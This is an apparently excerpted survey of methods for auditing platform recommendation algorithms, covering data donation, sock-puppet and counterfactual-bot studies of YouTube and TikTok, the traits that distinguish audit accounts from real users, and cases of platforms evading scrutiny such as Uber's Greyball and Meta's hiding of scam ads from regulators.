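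Following up with people who refuse to donate their data looks more promising than tailoring the first invitation. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) first tailored invitations for people with low digital skills or low trust in science. Stated willingness rose by 6% and 11%, but neither increase was statistically significant. They then answered the specific objections of people who had refused, and 5% of them changed their minds, though some might have done so after any second request.

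Making donation easier may help more than explaining it. In the Dutch study, iPhone owners, who had nine steps to follow, donated far more often than Samsung users, who had seventeen. The researchers did not assign the phones at random, so some of the difference may reflect who buys each brand.

Researchers can also check their sample against known totals. The Markup compared its sample with the census and the election result and found too few Hispanic people and Trump voters. A platform's public view counts would provide a more direct check on what people see. If two videos from rival parties each have a million public views, but donors watched one of them four times as often as the other, the sample is probably skewed. But public counts usually combine all countries, and they can't reveal a bias in content that nobody thought to compare.

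*Digital Traces via Data Donations*, a set of teaching slides, sums up attempts to make samples more representative as "limited studies, limited success". It quotes a proposal to compare the biases of different methods instead of looking for a perfect benchmark. An extension that misses phone use and a donated file that omits unopened videos have different gaps, so a finding that appears in both is less likely to result from either gap. But the two methods can share a bias. Hase and Haim's donors leaned left, and 62% of the people in Stray and colleagues' extension study were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

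## Whether the algorithm or the user is responsible

A script that always opens the top recommendation measures possible exposure, which is what a platform would show someone who behaved that way, rather than typical exposure, which is what its users see. Few people use a platform this way. They search, follow links from other sites, return to channels they like and ignore most of what the platform offers. An audit with such scripts may therefore find a path to extreme videos that hardly anyone takes.

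Records of real users have a different weakness. If a person watched 50 extreme videos, YouTube may have recommended them, or the person may have gone looking for them. Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly about YouTube and far-right politics.

### The dispute over YouTube

By 2019, campaigners and journalists were claiming that YouTube drew viewers step by step towards extremism. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues tested this claim on 349 channels in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They sorted the channels into three communities and a comparison group of media channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied embracing them, and the "alt-right" openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate.

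The researchers collected more than two million video recommendations and 10,000 channel recommendations, none personalised by viewing history. They then simulated a viewer who followed successive recommendations. Starting from the Intellectual Dark Web, this viewer easily reached the alt-lite, but could reach the alt-right only through recommended channels.

The researchers also analysed 72 million comments. About half of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on channels in the two milder communities. People who had at first commented only on the milder channels consistently moved on to alt-right ones. This is good evidence that some people moved towards the alt-right, but not that YouTube caused this, because people whose views were already changing for other reasons would show the same pattern of comments.

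Other researchers used panels of people who let them record their browsing. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) summarises two of these studies. In one, Chen and colleagues examined the browsing of 915 people for the Anti-Defamation League. They found that 9.2% had watched a video from an extreme channel, but less than 1% of the recommendations people followed came from one. The other, led by Homa Hosseinmardi, covered more than 300,000 people and found that 8.5% of views of extreme videos came from homepage recommendations and 31.8% from recommendations beside or after another video, so about 60% came by other routes.

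Researchers disagree about what the larger study found. Haroon and colleagues say that a significant percentage of its users moved from moderate to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi's team later wrote that average consumption of radical videos did not rise over time and closely matched what people read elsewhere on the web. Both accounts could be true if other users moved from extreme to moderate videos.

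Haroon and colleagues thought that a crawl without viewing histories couldn't detect how YouTube responds to a viewer's politics, and that a panel couldn't separate YouTube's choices from the viewer's. They therefore trained 100,000 sock puppets on five ideologies, from left to right. Each puppet, a browser with no YouTube account, watched 100 random videos from its assigned ideology for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations from a fixed seed video.

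To score a video's politics, they found the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known liberals (L) and conservatives (C) those people followed:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

With 30 conservatives and 10 liberals, for example, the slant is 0.5, which the study classed as centre-right. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommended videos matching the puppets' politics, and that the videos became more radical along the trail of recommendations, especially for right-leaning puppets.

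The researchers argue that only YouTube's recommendations can explain this result, because the puppets had no preferences of their own. But the researchers chose what each puppet watched, and 50 minutes of political clips from one side may be unlike what most people watch.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose far-right videos make up 1% of what YouTube recommends to a new visitor, 20% of what it recommends to a heavy viewer of such videos, and 50% of what that viewer watches. The heavy viewer's recommendations are very biased compared with the new visitor's, but moderate compared with what the heavy viewer watches.

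### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues made the second comparison directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They gave bots the viewing histories of real people, then had some of the bots ignore what those people did next.

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took runs of 120 consecutive videos from the records of people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. Of the 12,969 runs with at least a minute of news, only 144, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos. The main experiment used 93 of these and 32 centrist runs. The researchers classified each run by its first 60 videos, so that later viewing could not affect the selection.

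For each run, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the same 60 videos. YouTube then had the same evidence about all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot followed a different rule:

| Bot | Videos 1 to 60 | Videos 61 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The person's history | The rest of the person's history |
| Up next | The person's history | The top recommendation in the sidebar |
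| Random sidebar | The person's history | A random choice from the top 30 in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | The person's history | A random choice from the top 15 on the homepage |

The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and halved the pauses between videos. Because identical accounts can see different things, the researchers repeated the experiment an average of 2.6 times for each run. They reused accounts after clearing the watch history and checked that the first recommendations afterwards showed no trace of the old topics.

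They scored each channel's politics, with positive scores for the right, and calculated:

preference = average score of the person's videos − average score of the bot's videos

If the person's next 60 videos averaged 0.20 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.12, the preference would be the difference, 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute this difference to the person, because YouTube's recommendations alone led to milder videos. On their scale, 0.08 is one standard deviation, and videos scoring above 0.16 count as far-right.

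The four bots watched videos with similar scores when they had centrist histories. With far-right histories, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control, and the gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right content. The researchers found similar results in separate experiments with far-left histories, and when the accounts with the heaviest far-right histories also subscribed to their three most-visited channels.

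They also fitted a regression to the gaps and took its positive constant as confirmation that YouTube moderates what people watch. The constant was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. But as they write the equation, the constant is the predicted gap for a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, not the average gap, so the direct comparison between bots is better evidence.

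The design can also test whether YouTube overreacts to a burst of interest. Earlier work found that people who watched two to four far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them. In the experiment, the gap between the person and the bots grew with the length of the burst, so the later increase in viewing seems to come more from the person than from YouTube.

However, the subtraction does not fully isolate a person's preferences, because the control bot repeats what someone watched with recommendations on the screen, not what they would have watched without them. For example, a person might find 10 far-right videos out of 60 by searching and following links, but watch 20 when they can also pick out far-right videos from the recommendations. If a bot that always takes the top recommendation watched 12, the method would show YouTube having a moderating effect of eight videos,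 although the person watched ten more than they would have without recommendations. YouTube may also have helped form the tastes that the first 60 videos reveal.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that automatically following YouTube's recommendations did not take these viewers further right than they were already going, but much weaker evidence that they would have watched as many far-right videos without any recommendations.

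### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and a few far-right recommendations still appeared there 90 videos after the switch.

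This fits the recency bias that Chandio and colleagues found on YouTube, at least for the sidebar. It also suggests that someone can get away from far-right recommendations fairly quickly if they stop watching far-right videos altogether. The bots switched completely from one video to the next, which people trying to change a habit may not manage.

The findings apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube made changes that it said had cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran their crawl in mid-2019, so YouTube itself may have differed between the two studies. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to the same videos watched at the original pace.

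The disagreement with Haroon and colleagues is harder to explain by date, since their audit also came after the changes. The choice of baseline explains part of it, but the findings also conflict on whether recommendations become more extreme along a trail. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no sign that they do. Their bots had accounts and followed mixed, real watch histories, whereas Haroon's puppets had no accounts and watched only political videos. In preliminary tests, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations reflected watch history differently for visitors without an account. Chandio and colleagues found no significant effect of logging in, but they tested too few accounts to rule one out.

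### When a bot opens what people ignore

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, offer a way to reconcile the audits with the panels. They ask why people mostly reach extreme content by routes other than its recommendations if a recommender favours such content. Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the 2019 crawl and the counterfactual bots project.

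One study simulated a recommender that uses collaborative filtering, recommending what people with similar histories have watched. Each simulated user benefited more from some items than from others. Extreme content was niche, so most users got little benefit from it. Users who blindly followed the recommendations were led to niche content, but users who could choose rarely picked it. The recommender learned from those choices and could end up showing less of it.

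A bot that clicks at random can be much more likely than a person to open an extreme video, even when both are shown the same recommendations. If one of every ten recommended videos is extreme, the bot has an 88% chance of opening at least one in 20 clicks (1 − 0.9²⁰). A person who is 20 times less likely to choose the extreme video than any of the other nine has about a 10% chance. This assumes that the recommendations stay the same. If the platform also learned from the person's choices, the person's chance would be lower still.

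The same reasoning applies in reverse to people drawn to extreme content. Someone 20 times more likely to choose the extreme video than any other would open it on 69% of clicks, and the recommender would learn from those clicks too. A bot that clicks at random therefore overstates the risk for most users and understates it for the few most interested in extreme content. An auditor studying vulnerable people has to model their preferences rather than an average user's.

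The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it holds on YouTube. Records of people's actual choices provide some support. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommenders on two datasets in which items carried warnings about content such as gore or pornography. Personalised methods amplified this content least in both datasets. Recommending the most popular items amplified it most in the first dataset, and recommending items at random did in the second. On the first dataset, the best personalised method recommended fewer items with warnings than people's own histories contained. But these were standard methods, and a commercial platform may rank content differently, for example to keep people watching.

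### Joining test accounts to real histories

On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, users choose less because the next video starts without a menu, and they see part of it before they can skip it. *Recommending Toxicity*, by Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre, describes a test with ten accounts on ten blank smartphones, five on each platform. All the accounts with a male identity received anti-feminist and other extremist content, whether they looked for general or male supremacist material. An existing taste for extremism can't explain the result for the accounts that looked for general material. But the test can't show how often men in general get such videos.

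Researchers need real users for that. Movember's *Inside the manosphere* (2026) reports on an analysis of 142 young men's TikTok viewing histories. TikTok's files include videos that people swiped past, so these histories are much closer to a record of typical exposure than YouTube's are. However, people who volunteer their data may see different videos from those who don't.

Vombatkere and colleagues used both bots and donated data in their 2024 study of TikTok, one of the two audits that Mosnar and colleagues later tried to repeat. With both, researchers can change one thing a bot does and measure the effect, and use the donated histories to check whether the bots' feeds resemble those of real users.

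Copying histories, as the counterfactual bots did, would be harder on TikTok because its files omit viewing times and an auditor can't make the feed play a chosen series of videos. The cloning method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* could avoid the second problem because it needs no playback. With a donor's consent, researchers might use it to create several copies of a real user and have each behave differently, though they would first have to estimate the viewing times.

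### Six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys

For some questions, typical exposure matters much less. If a regulator wants to know whether TikTok's safeguards can fail to keep self-harm videos away from a child, one well-documented account is enough to show that they can, even if most children get a different feed. On a platform with ten million young users, if only one in a thousand behaves as that account did, 10,000 of them could still be affected.

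The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has run tests of this kind for years. In December 2022, it reported that TikTok was promoting videos about self-harm and eating disorders to accounts the group had created for fictional teenagers in four countries (The Star, *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide*, 2022). The group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a new test, *The Looks Trap*, on 19 November 2026, according to Antipov's *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* (2026). The results drew press coverage in December.

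*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new test, which concerned looksmaxxing, an online trend in which young men try to improve their appearance, sometimes with drugs, extreme diets or deliberate injuries to the face. Researchers opened six accounts in the US, the UK and Ireland, each in the name of a 13-year-old boy. To imitate boys who were anxious about their bodies, they lingered on and liked videos about looks, fitness and building muscle, and scrolled the For You page for two hours. The accounts received 6,781 posts.

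The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that one of six TikTok accounts received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received content about suicide or self-harm within five. By the end, five of the six had received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and the researchers judged that three had fallen into a "rabbit hole" of such content. In the second hour, they classified one recommendation in four as breaking TikTok's own rules, or about one every 29 seconds.

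TikTok replied that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app, and that six simulated accounts can't represent all teenagers. It also pointed to its teen safety features and the keyword filters that parents can set.

The test can't show what proportion of teenagers see such content, as TikTok points out, but it does support the narrower claim that TikTok recommended posts about suicide or self-harm to accounts registered to 13-year-olds after they had shown an interest in physical appearance. The first such post on each account is the clearest evidence, because earlier interest in self-harm posts on the feed can't explain it. The accounts' unusual behaviour doesn't refute this claim, since safeguards also have to protect children who are anxious about their bodies and linger on videos about body image.

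The test also gives a rough idea of how common the problem is among accounts that behave this way. If the six accounts were independent, a result of five out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. The thousands of posts don't narrow this range, because posts from the same account are not independent.

The claim that the algorithm itself escalates is less well supported. TikTok recommended suicide and self-harm content 19 times as often in the second hour as in the first. But the Center for Countering Digital Harm writes that this increase came after its researchers had "simulated worsening body anxiety", so the accounts' behaviour and the feed changed together. To separate the algorithm's effect from that of the behaviour, the researchers would have needed matching accounts that kept behaving as they had in the first hour. Accounts with an adult's age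 and the same behaviour would also have shown whether TikTok's protections for minors made any difference.

The times depend on how fast the accounts scrolled. The six accounts ran for two hours each and saw 6,781 posts in total, an average of 6.4 seconds per post. At that pace, an account sees about 75 posts in eight minutes. A boy who spent 20 seconds on each post would need 25 minutes to see as many, though TikTok might also respond differently to someone who watched for longer. Reporting the number of posts as well as the minutes would make the result easier to compare with other tests, such as The Wall Street Journal's.

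At least one real teenager had a comparable feed that was documented, the 16-year-old from New York who saw mostly videos with themes such as sadness in the two weeks before his suicide. His case shows that such feeds also occur outside test accounts, but it doesn't establish what caused his death or how many others had similar feeds.

Even fully knowing the cause would not settle who is responsible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who attribute most partisan viewing on YouTube to its users, explicitly leave open whether platforms should be responsible for reducing the harm from such content. A 13-year-old may well linger on a video because it relates to a worry they already have, but TikTok still chooses the next video. TikTok also holds the records that could show how many 13-year-olds behave as these six accounts did, and what it recommended to them.

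## Patterns that set audit accounts apart from ordinary users

A controlled experiment needs accounts that differ in only one respect and behave consistently from day to day. Real people differ in many respects and behave less consistently, so much of what an auditor does to make accounts comparable also makes them less like the users they represent.

*The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (Zeber, Bird and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how inconsistent ordinary browsing is. The researchers compared 2019 browsing records from about 52,000 Firefox users, who had opted in to such research, with those of crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically. For each visit they listed the third-party domains, the outside addresses a page contacts, for example to load an advertisement. When a crawler returned to a website after a day, the Jaccard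 similarity between its two lists was above 0.8 for the vast majority of sites. For people, the average was 0.4. A crawler reopens the same page while a person may open a different one, so much of the gap may come from what people chose to read, and an experiment has to remove that kind of variation.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini and colleagues write that sock-puppet audits are easier to control than studies of real users, but that the puppets often follow unrealistic scripts. They used a language model with detailed personas to run their own accounts on X, yet the design still called for 80 accounts per persona, all with identical instructions.

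According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake so that the results still apply to ordinary use. But an unusual trait can distort a result even if the platform never recognises the account as fake. For example, Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok's records lacked likes and follows for ordinary website users as well as for their own accounts, which suggests that the website caused the gaps, rather than TikTok suspecting the accounts were fake.

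The patterns fall into four groups, each of which comes from a reasonable design choice:

| Group | Typical signs | Why auditors end up with them |
|---|---|---|
| Account | New, few contacts, no past | A fresh account has no history that could affect the result |
| Behaviour | One interest, fixed viewing times, steady activity, no posts | Simple behaviour is easy to repeat and interpret, and posting would affect real users |
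| Technical | Automated browser, website instead of app, network location that doesn't fit | Software can run many accounts cheaply, and relays save travelling to other countries |
| Group | Near-copies created and active together | A fair comparison needs matching accounts at the same moment |

### Accounts without a past

Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may show new accounts a wider mix of videos to learn what their users like. If so, an audit with new accounts would underestimate how strongly TikTok personalises the feeds of established users. Their own accounts ran for at most 16 days, which was too short to test this.

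The X audit shows how much results can change in the first few days. On the accounts' first day, the For You feed contained 14.5% more posts by authors with above-median followings than the Following feed did. Over the first week, the excess was only 3.3%, no longer distinguishable from zero. Left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in the For You feed on the first day but only 6.2% less common over the week, which was also indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who stopped after one day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts.

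Morosini and colleagues think X's algorithm was adjusting to the accounts' behaviour. The news also changed quickly after the election, so some of the shift may have been unrelated to the accounts' age. To separate these effects, an auditor would have to compare accounts of different ages on the same dates. The estimates barely moved after the first week, but no account was active for more than 23 days, so even the later figures describe new users.

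The simulation in *Auditing the audits* showed that audits using accounts with few contacts underestimate how much ranking changes the age of the posts most people see.

### One interest and a regular routine

Pecher and colleagues' test accounts watched and liked every TikTok video that matched their assigned interests and skipped the rest. In the donated histories that Zannettou and colleagues analysed, real users finished fewer than half of their videos. Real users also like some videos on a topic and ignore others. The test accounts therefore gave TikTok much clearer evidence of their interests than most people do, so their feeds may have narrowed faster.

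Giving an account a single neutral interest can also affect which topics stay in its feed. The political and conspiracy-themed accounts in that audit had only one other interest, cooking, which turned out to be very popular on TikTok and took over many of their feeds. A real user might also like football, a few musicians and a neighbour's dog videos, which would all compete with cooking. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that one neutral topic may not represent how complex real users are.

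Most accounts also scrolled for about an hour a day, which the researchers chose because it is the average for real users. But real usage varies a lot around that average. Someone who averages an hour may spend three hours on TikTok on Sunday and none on Monday.

Using a language model to choose the actions doesn't necessarily make an account less regular. The X accounts reacted to about 63% of the posts they saw, and they ignored five or more posts in a row in only 1.2% of the gaps between two reactions. A person who reacted to one post in ten at random would do so in 59% of gaps (0.9⁵). The researchers had no human comparison group, but few people are likely to react this steadily.

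The researchers never had the accounts post anything, because they wanted to limit the accounts' effect on other users. This ethical precaution makes test accounts less like ordinary users. It is unclear whether platforms treat silent accounts with more suspicion. Most of the 15 accounts that TikTok banned after the audit by Mosnar and colleagues came from tests in which accounts only watched videos. But 12 of the 17 tests were of that kind, so most of the banned accounts would probably have come from them anyway.

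### Automated and human browsing compared

The best evidence on automated browsers comes from research on online tracking. That research doesn't measure recommendations, so it can only suggest what might go wrong in an audit of a feed.

In the Firefox study, the crawler contacted a median of 6.1 known tracking domains per website, compared with 1.9 for people. But the rates at which the crawler and the users encountered browser fingerprinting, which identifies a device from details such as its fonts and graphics hardware, differed by at most one percentage point. The crawler ran from a Google data centre and opened each site in a new browser, whereas people's browsers generally kept cookies and cached files from earlier visits. The study can't show whether websites recognised the crawler as a program or responded to one of these differences.

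Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, tried to isolate the effects of the browser and the network. They visited the home pages of 25,000 popular websites with two browser configurations, one obviously automated and one closer to an ordinary desktop browser. They ran both simultaneously from a university, a home connection and a cloud provider, and repeated the whole exercise three times. For about 19% of advertising and tracking domains, the volume of traffic on the home connection differed between the two browsers by a factor of roughly 1.4 or more.

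Jueckstock and colleagues write in their introduction that the obviously automated browser missed up to 19% of these domains, but their results show that almost half of that 19% received more traffic from that browser. The network also mattered, though less than the browser. Because the study had no human visitors, they treat their figures as a lower bound on the difference between crawlers and people.

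*Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) compared an automated crawl with real browsing by thirty paid participants, who visited 3,000 websites between them. The crawl covered the same websites but missed 45% of those where participants had encountered fingerprinting. The researchers attribute this mainly to login pages, cookie banners and scripts that start only after signs of human activity.

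An older study, *Browser Feature Usage on the Modern Web* (2016), found a smaller gap. Researchers browsed websites by hand for 90 seconds each and counted the types of browser function the sites used. In 83.7% of cases, they found none that automated visits had missed. The size and even the direction of the gap therefore depend on what researchers measure.

### Getting past the first page

Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, compared several crawlers on 2,000 websites and recruited 26 people to browse some of the same sites. Websites refused the crawlers at similar rates on landing pages, but the rates diverged on later pages. On sites where each crawler had reached at least six pages, refusals of a standard automated browser rose from 0.2% of landing pages to 10.4% of the next five pages. On inner pages that the participants also visited, websites refused people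 at most 0.4% of the time.

This may explain why Jueckstock and colleagues, who visited only home pages, found so few refusals. Of their 25,000 websites, 72 consistently failed to load only from the cloud provider, and 69 failed only in the obviously automated browser. An auditor who checks only that the first page has loaded could miss a problem that begins on the second.

A crawler that can open every page may still not encounter what a person would. When Sakib and colleagues changed only the automation software, refusals fell sharply but the number of tracking companies they recorded stayed the same. Their crawlers controlled by a language model recorded 82% to 87% of the tracking companies that participants had encountered on the same pages, compared with 58% to 68% for conventional crawlers. But about half of what the model-run crawlers recorded had not appeared in the participants'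 visits.

Much of this surplus came from how long the crawlers stayed. On pages that participants and one of the model-run crawlers both visited, the median record lasted 6.8 seconds for the participants and 26.6 seconds for the crawler, which recorded 71% more tracking companies. When the researchers cut each of the crawler's records to the length of the participant's visit, the surplus disappeared. The same cut reduced the other model-run crawler's surplus from 76% to 28%. A longer visit can therefore change a measurement whether or not the website detects that the visitor is a program.

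Language models also behave differently from people on a page. In *FP-Agent* (2026), people generally scrolled for longer and more variably than AI browsing agents, and mouse movement was among the strongest signals for telling the two apart. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that behaviour can distinguish agents from one another even when their network traces look similar.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) predicted that agents would act in bursts, with pauses while the model computed the next action. Yet the two features that proved necessary for detection were simple measures of mouse use, unrelated to these pauses. All three studies show what a website could detect, but they don't show what X or TikTok actually detects.

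### Near-copies that run together

Auditors have good reasons to run near-identical accounts at the same time. Chandio and colleagues, for example, ran at least eight identical, synchronised crawls for each setting on YouTube, partly to reduce the influence of the platform's own A/B tests. But accounts that appear together and do the same things are more conspicuous than a single account would be.

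Synchronised visits can also cause failures on sites that aren't trying to identify audits. Jueckstock and colleagues were puzzled to find 30 websites that failed only in their more realistic browser. They suggest that some sites limit the number of requests from one address. The obviously automated browser started slightly faster, so the realistic one would usually have arrived second and hit the limit.

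If a platform is equally suspicious of all the accounts in an audit, a comparison between them may still be roughly right, although the overall levels could be wrong. Unequal suspicion can create a false difference. Suppose political posts make up 30% of an ordinary feed, but a platform reduces this to 24% for accounts it suspects. If it suspects half the test accounts and none of the controls, the test accounts will average 27%. The auditor will then find a three-point effect from a trait that doesn't change what ordinary users are recommended.

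Morosini and colleagues found no significant difference in how long X accounts with different ages, genders or locations remained active. They did not apply the same test to the accounts that failed at sign-up. They argue that these failures can't bias the results because the accounts in each group were interchangeable. But each account had its own name, email address and network connection, so the accounts that passed verification may have differed from those that failed in ways that X could detect.

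The failures also varied by group. The auditors planned 280 accounts for each group but successfully deployed 219 in the baseline group and only 191 in the group with a changed location. A chi-squared test across all four groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. It is still large enough that auditors should report sign-up failures by group as well as later losses.

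### How weak signs add up

None of these traits is strong evidence by itself, because plenty of ordinary users have new accounts, follow hardly anyone or never post. A platform can learn more by combining several traits.

Suppose three independent traits each occur in 90% of puppets and 5% of ordinary users, and one account in 10,000 is a puppet. A platform with ten million accounts would then have 1,000 puppets:

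| Traits an account must have | Puppets with all of them | Ordinary users with all of them | Probability that such an account is a puppet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| One | 900 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Two | 810 | 24,998 | 3% |
| Three | 729 | 1,250 | 37% |

Each trait is 18 times as common among puppets as among users (0.90/0.05), so each one multiplies the odds that an account is a puppet by 18. Three traits raise those odds from 1:9,999 to 5,832:9,999, a probability of about 37%, so most accounts with all three traits still belong to real people.

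In practice, traits are seldom independent. Someone who joined yesterday will usually have few contacts and no posts. Suppose each trait still occurs in 5% of users, but 1% of all users have all three because they are new. Then 99,990 real people share all three traits with the 729 puppets, and the probability that an account with these traits is a puppet falls to about 0.7%. A platform that acted on these three signs would mostly affect genuine newcomers. Traits from different groups, such as a new account and a network location that doesn't fit, are probably less closely related, so they are stronger evidence of a puppet when they occur together.

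Real people also run into these defences. Sakib and colleagues found that websites refused participants 3.0% of the time on landing pages that both participants and crawlers had visited. The participants had cleared their browsing data for the study, which may have made them look more like crawlers. Some of the refusals may also have been unrelated to bot detection.

The percentages in the example are invented because platforms rarely publish how accurately they detect automated accounts. Auditors can document a ban, a demand for verification or a page that doesn't load, but they usually have to infer the cause. Mosnar and colleagues reasonably suspect that faulty relay locations led to TikTok's bans, but the accounts were also new, automated and active at set times.

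A lack of bans is just as hard to interpret. Pecher and colleagues report that TikTok banned none of the accounts in their audit, although they describe its detection as strong. TikTok may not have recognised the accounts, or may have recognised them and left them alone.

### Whether volunteers stand out too

Volunteers usually use their own accounts, which have years of history and real contacts and so lack many of the signs of a sock puppet. But a study can make these accounts behave alike. For example, the extension that Krafft and colleagues used before the 2017 German election made every volunteer's browser run the same searches on the same schedule.

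Human participants in the browsing comparisons also followed instructions that made their browsing less natural. Sakib and colleagues gave each person 15 websites and asked them to visit at least ten inner pages on each, in a browser with no stored history and no other extensions. Annamalai and colleagues assigned each person 100 websites and told them to visit login pages, accept cookie banners and solve CAPTCHAs. Login pages and cookie banners were part of the reason the crawl missed fingerprinting, so the 45% gap might have been smaller if participants had been free to ignore or reject them.

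Zeber and colleagues recorded Firefox users who had no set tasks and had joined the research group at least six months earlier, so their browsing was probably closer to normal. These users had still chosen to take part, and Zeber and colleagues note that people may behave differently when they know they are being monitored.

Data donation can produce a more visible pattern, because a survey company may invite thousands of people on the same day and those who agree then request their files within a short period. Suppose a platform normally receives 100 such requests a day from one country, and a study adds 300. Three quarters of the people who request their data that day will be donors, compared with 37% in the example with three traits. The platform knows which accounts made the requests because it has to prepare a file for each one. That platforms could identify donors this way is an inference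 from how requests work, not a documented practice.

Such a burst can't change what the donors saw before they made their requests, so it poses little threat to a study of past viewing. It matters more if researchers ask the same people to donate again six months later, because the platform could have known throughout that time which accounts were likely to be in the study.

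## What platforms do when they recognise an audit, and what the law allows

When a platform notices an unusual account, it can block the account with the defences it uses against spammers, quietly limit what the account does or sees, or recognise an investigator and deliberately show that person something different. There is good evidence that social media platforms block audit accounts, and some evidence that they quietly limit them. Nobody has publicly proved that a platform recognised an audit of its feed and gave the auditors a special version, although Uber did something similar to city inspectors.

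### Routine defences and quiet limits

The bans and refused page loads that auditors report look mostly like routine defences, because ordinary users run into them too. When a platform bans an account, the auditor loses the account but knows that it happened. The data already collected are still usable, unless bans affect one group of accounts more than another.

When a platform restricts an account without telling its holder, the restriction is often called a shadow-ban. The term usually refers to hiding someone's posts from others, which hardly matters for a test account that never posts. Hidden limits on what an account sees, or on which of its actions the platform uses to personalise results, are a greater risk to an audit.

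According to X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) against Media Matters, a left-leaning American media watchdog, X has an ad filter for new users, which Media Matters avoided by using an account at least 30 days old. The complaint doesn't explain what the filter removes. The filter apparently applies to all new users rather than to suspected auditors, but an ad audit that used week-old accounts could still miss what established users see.

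An apparent limit on audit accounts can also have an innocent cause. Likes and follows were missing from TikTok's records, for example, but its website apparently failed to register ordinary users' likes and follows too.

### Uber's Greyball programme

The clearest case of different treatment comes from ride-hailing. Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On 5 December, a city official at a concert hall booked four Uber rides within half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to tag 17 riders' accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials. Uber denied 29 ride requests from the city's enforcement officers in two weeks. Greyball used data from the app to identify officials and stop them from getting rides. Fortune (2017)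 reported that it could also show that no cars were available.

Uber's Greyball programme looked like a run of cancelled bookings to the official at the concert hall. It was not public until The New York Times revealed it in March 2017. Uber then acknowledged the programme and said it would stop using it to target regulators.

Portland then checked whether Uber or Lyft had treated inspectors differently since April 2015. Officers had carried out more than 3,500 inspections of taxis and ride-hailing cars in that time. In the city they booked ride-hailing cars through the apps, so a company could have recognised their accounts and sent its best drivers. At the airport they walked up to waiting cars, so the companies had no booking to recognise. Drivers failed the same kinds of check at similar rates in both places, and the city found no sign of evasion in passengers' complaints either.

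The bureau acknowledged that this did not prove there had been none. For example, if airport drivers were better than average to begin with, the comparison could have missed a company that sent its best drivers to inspectors in the city.

### Meta and the searches for scam ads

Meta's response to regulators in Japan is harder to classify. In 2024, the regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta knew the regulators were using its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, as a simple test of how well it controlled scams.

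Meta's staff then worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, according to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). They repeated those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, aiming to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the requirement, and Meta adopted the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

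Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading, on the grounds that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but regulators who relied on the searches could still underestimate how many remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches find nothing, although 95% of the scam ads are still running.

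Uber gave inspectors a different service from other customers. Meta instead cleaned up its ad library, where it expected investigators to look, and everyone who searched the library saw the same results. Regulators can guard against such a clean-up by changing their search terms without notice, or by comparing the library with ads that volunteers' browsers have recorded.

### No proven case for feeds

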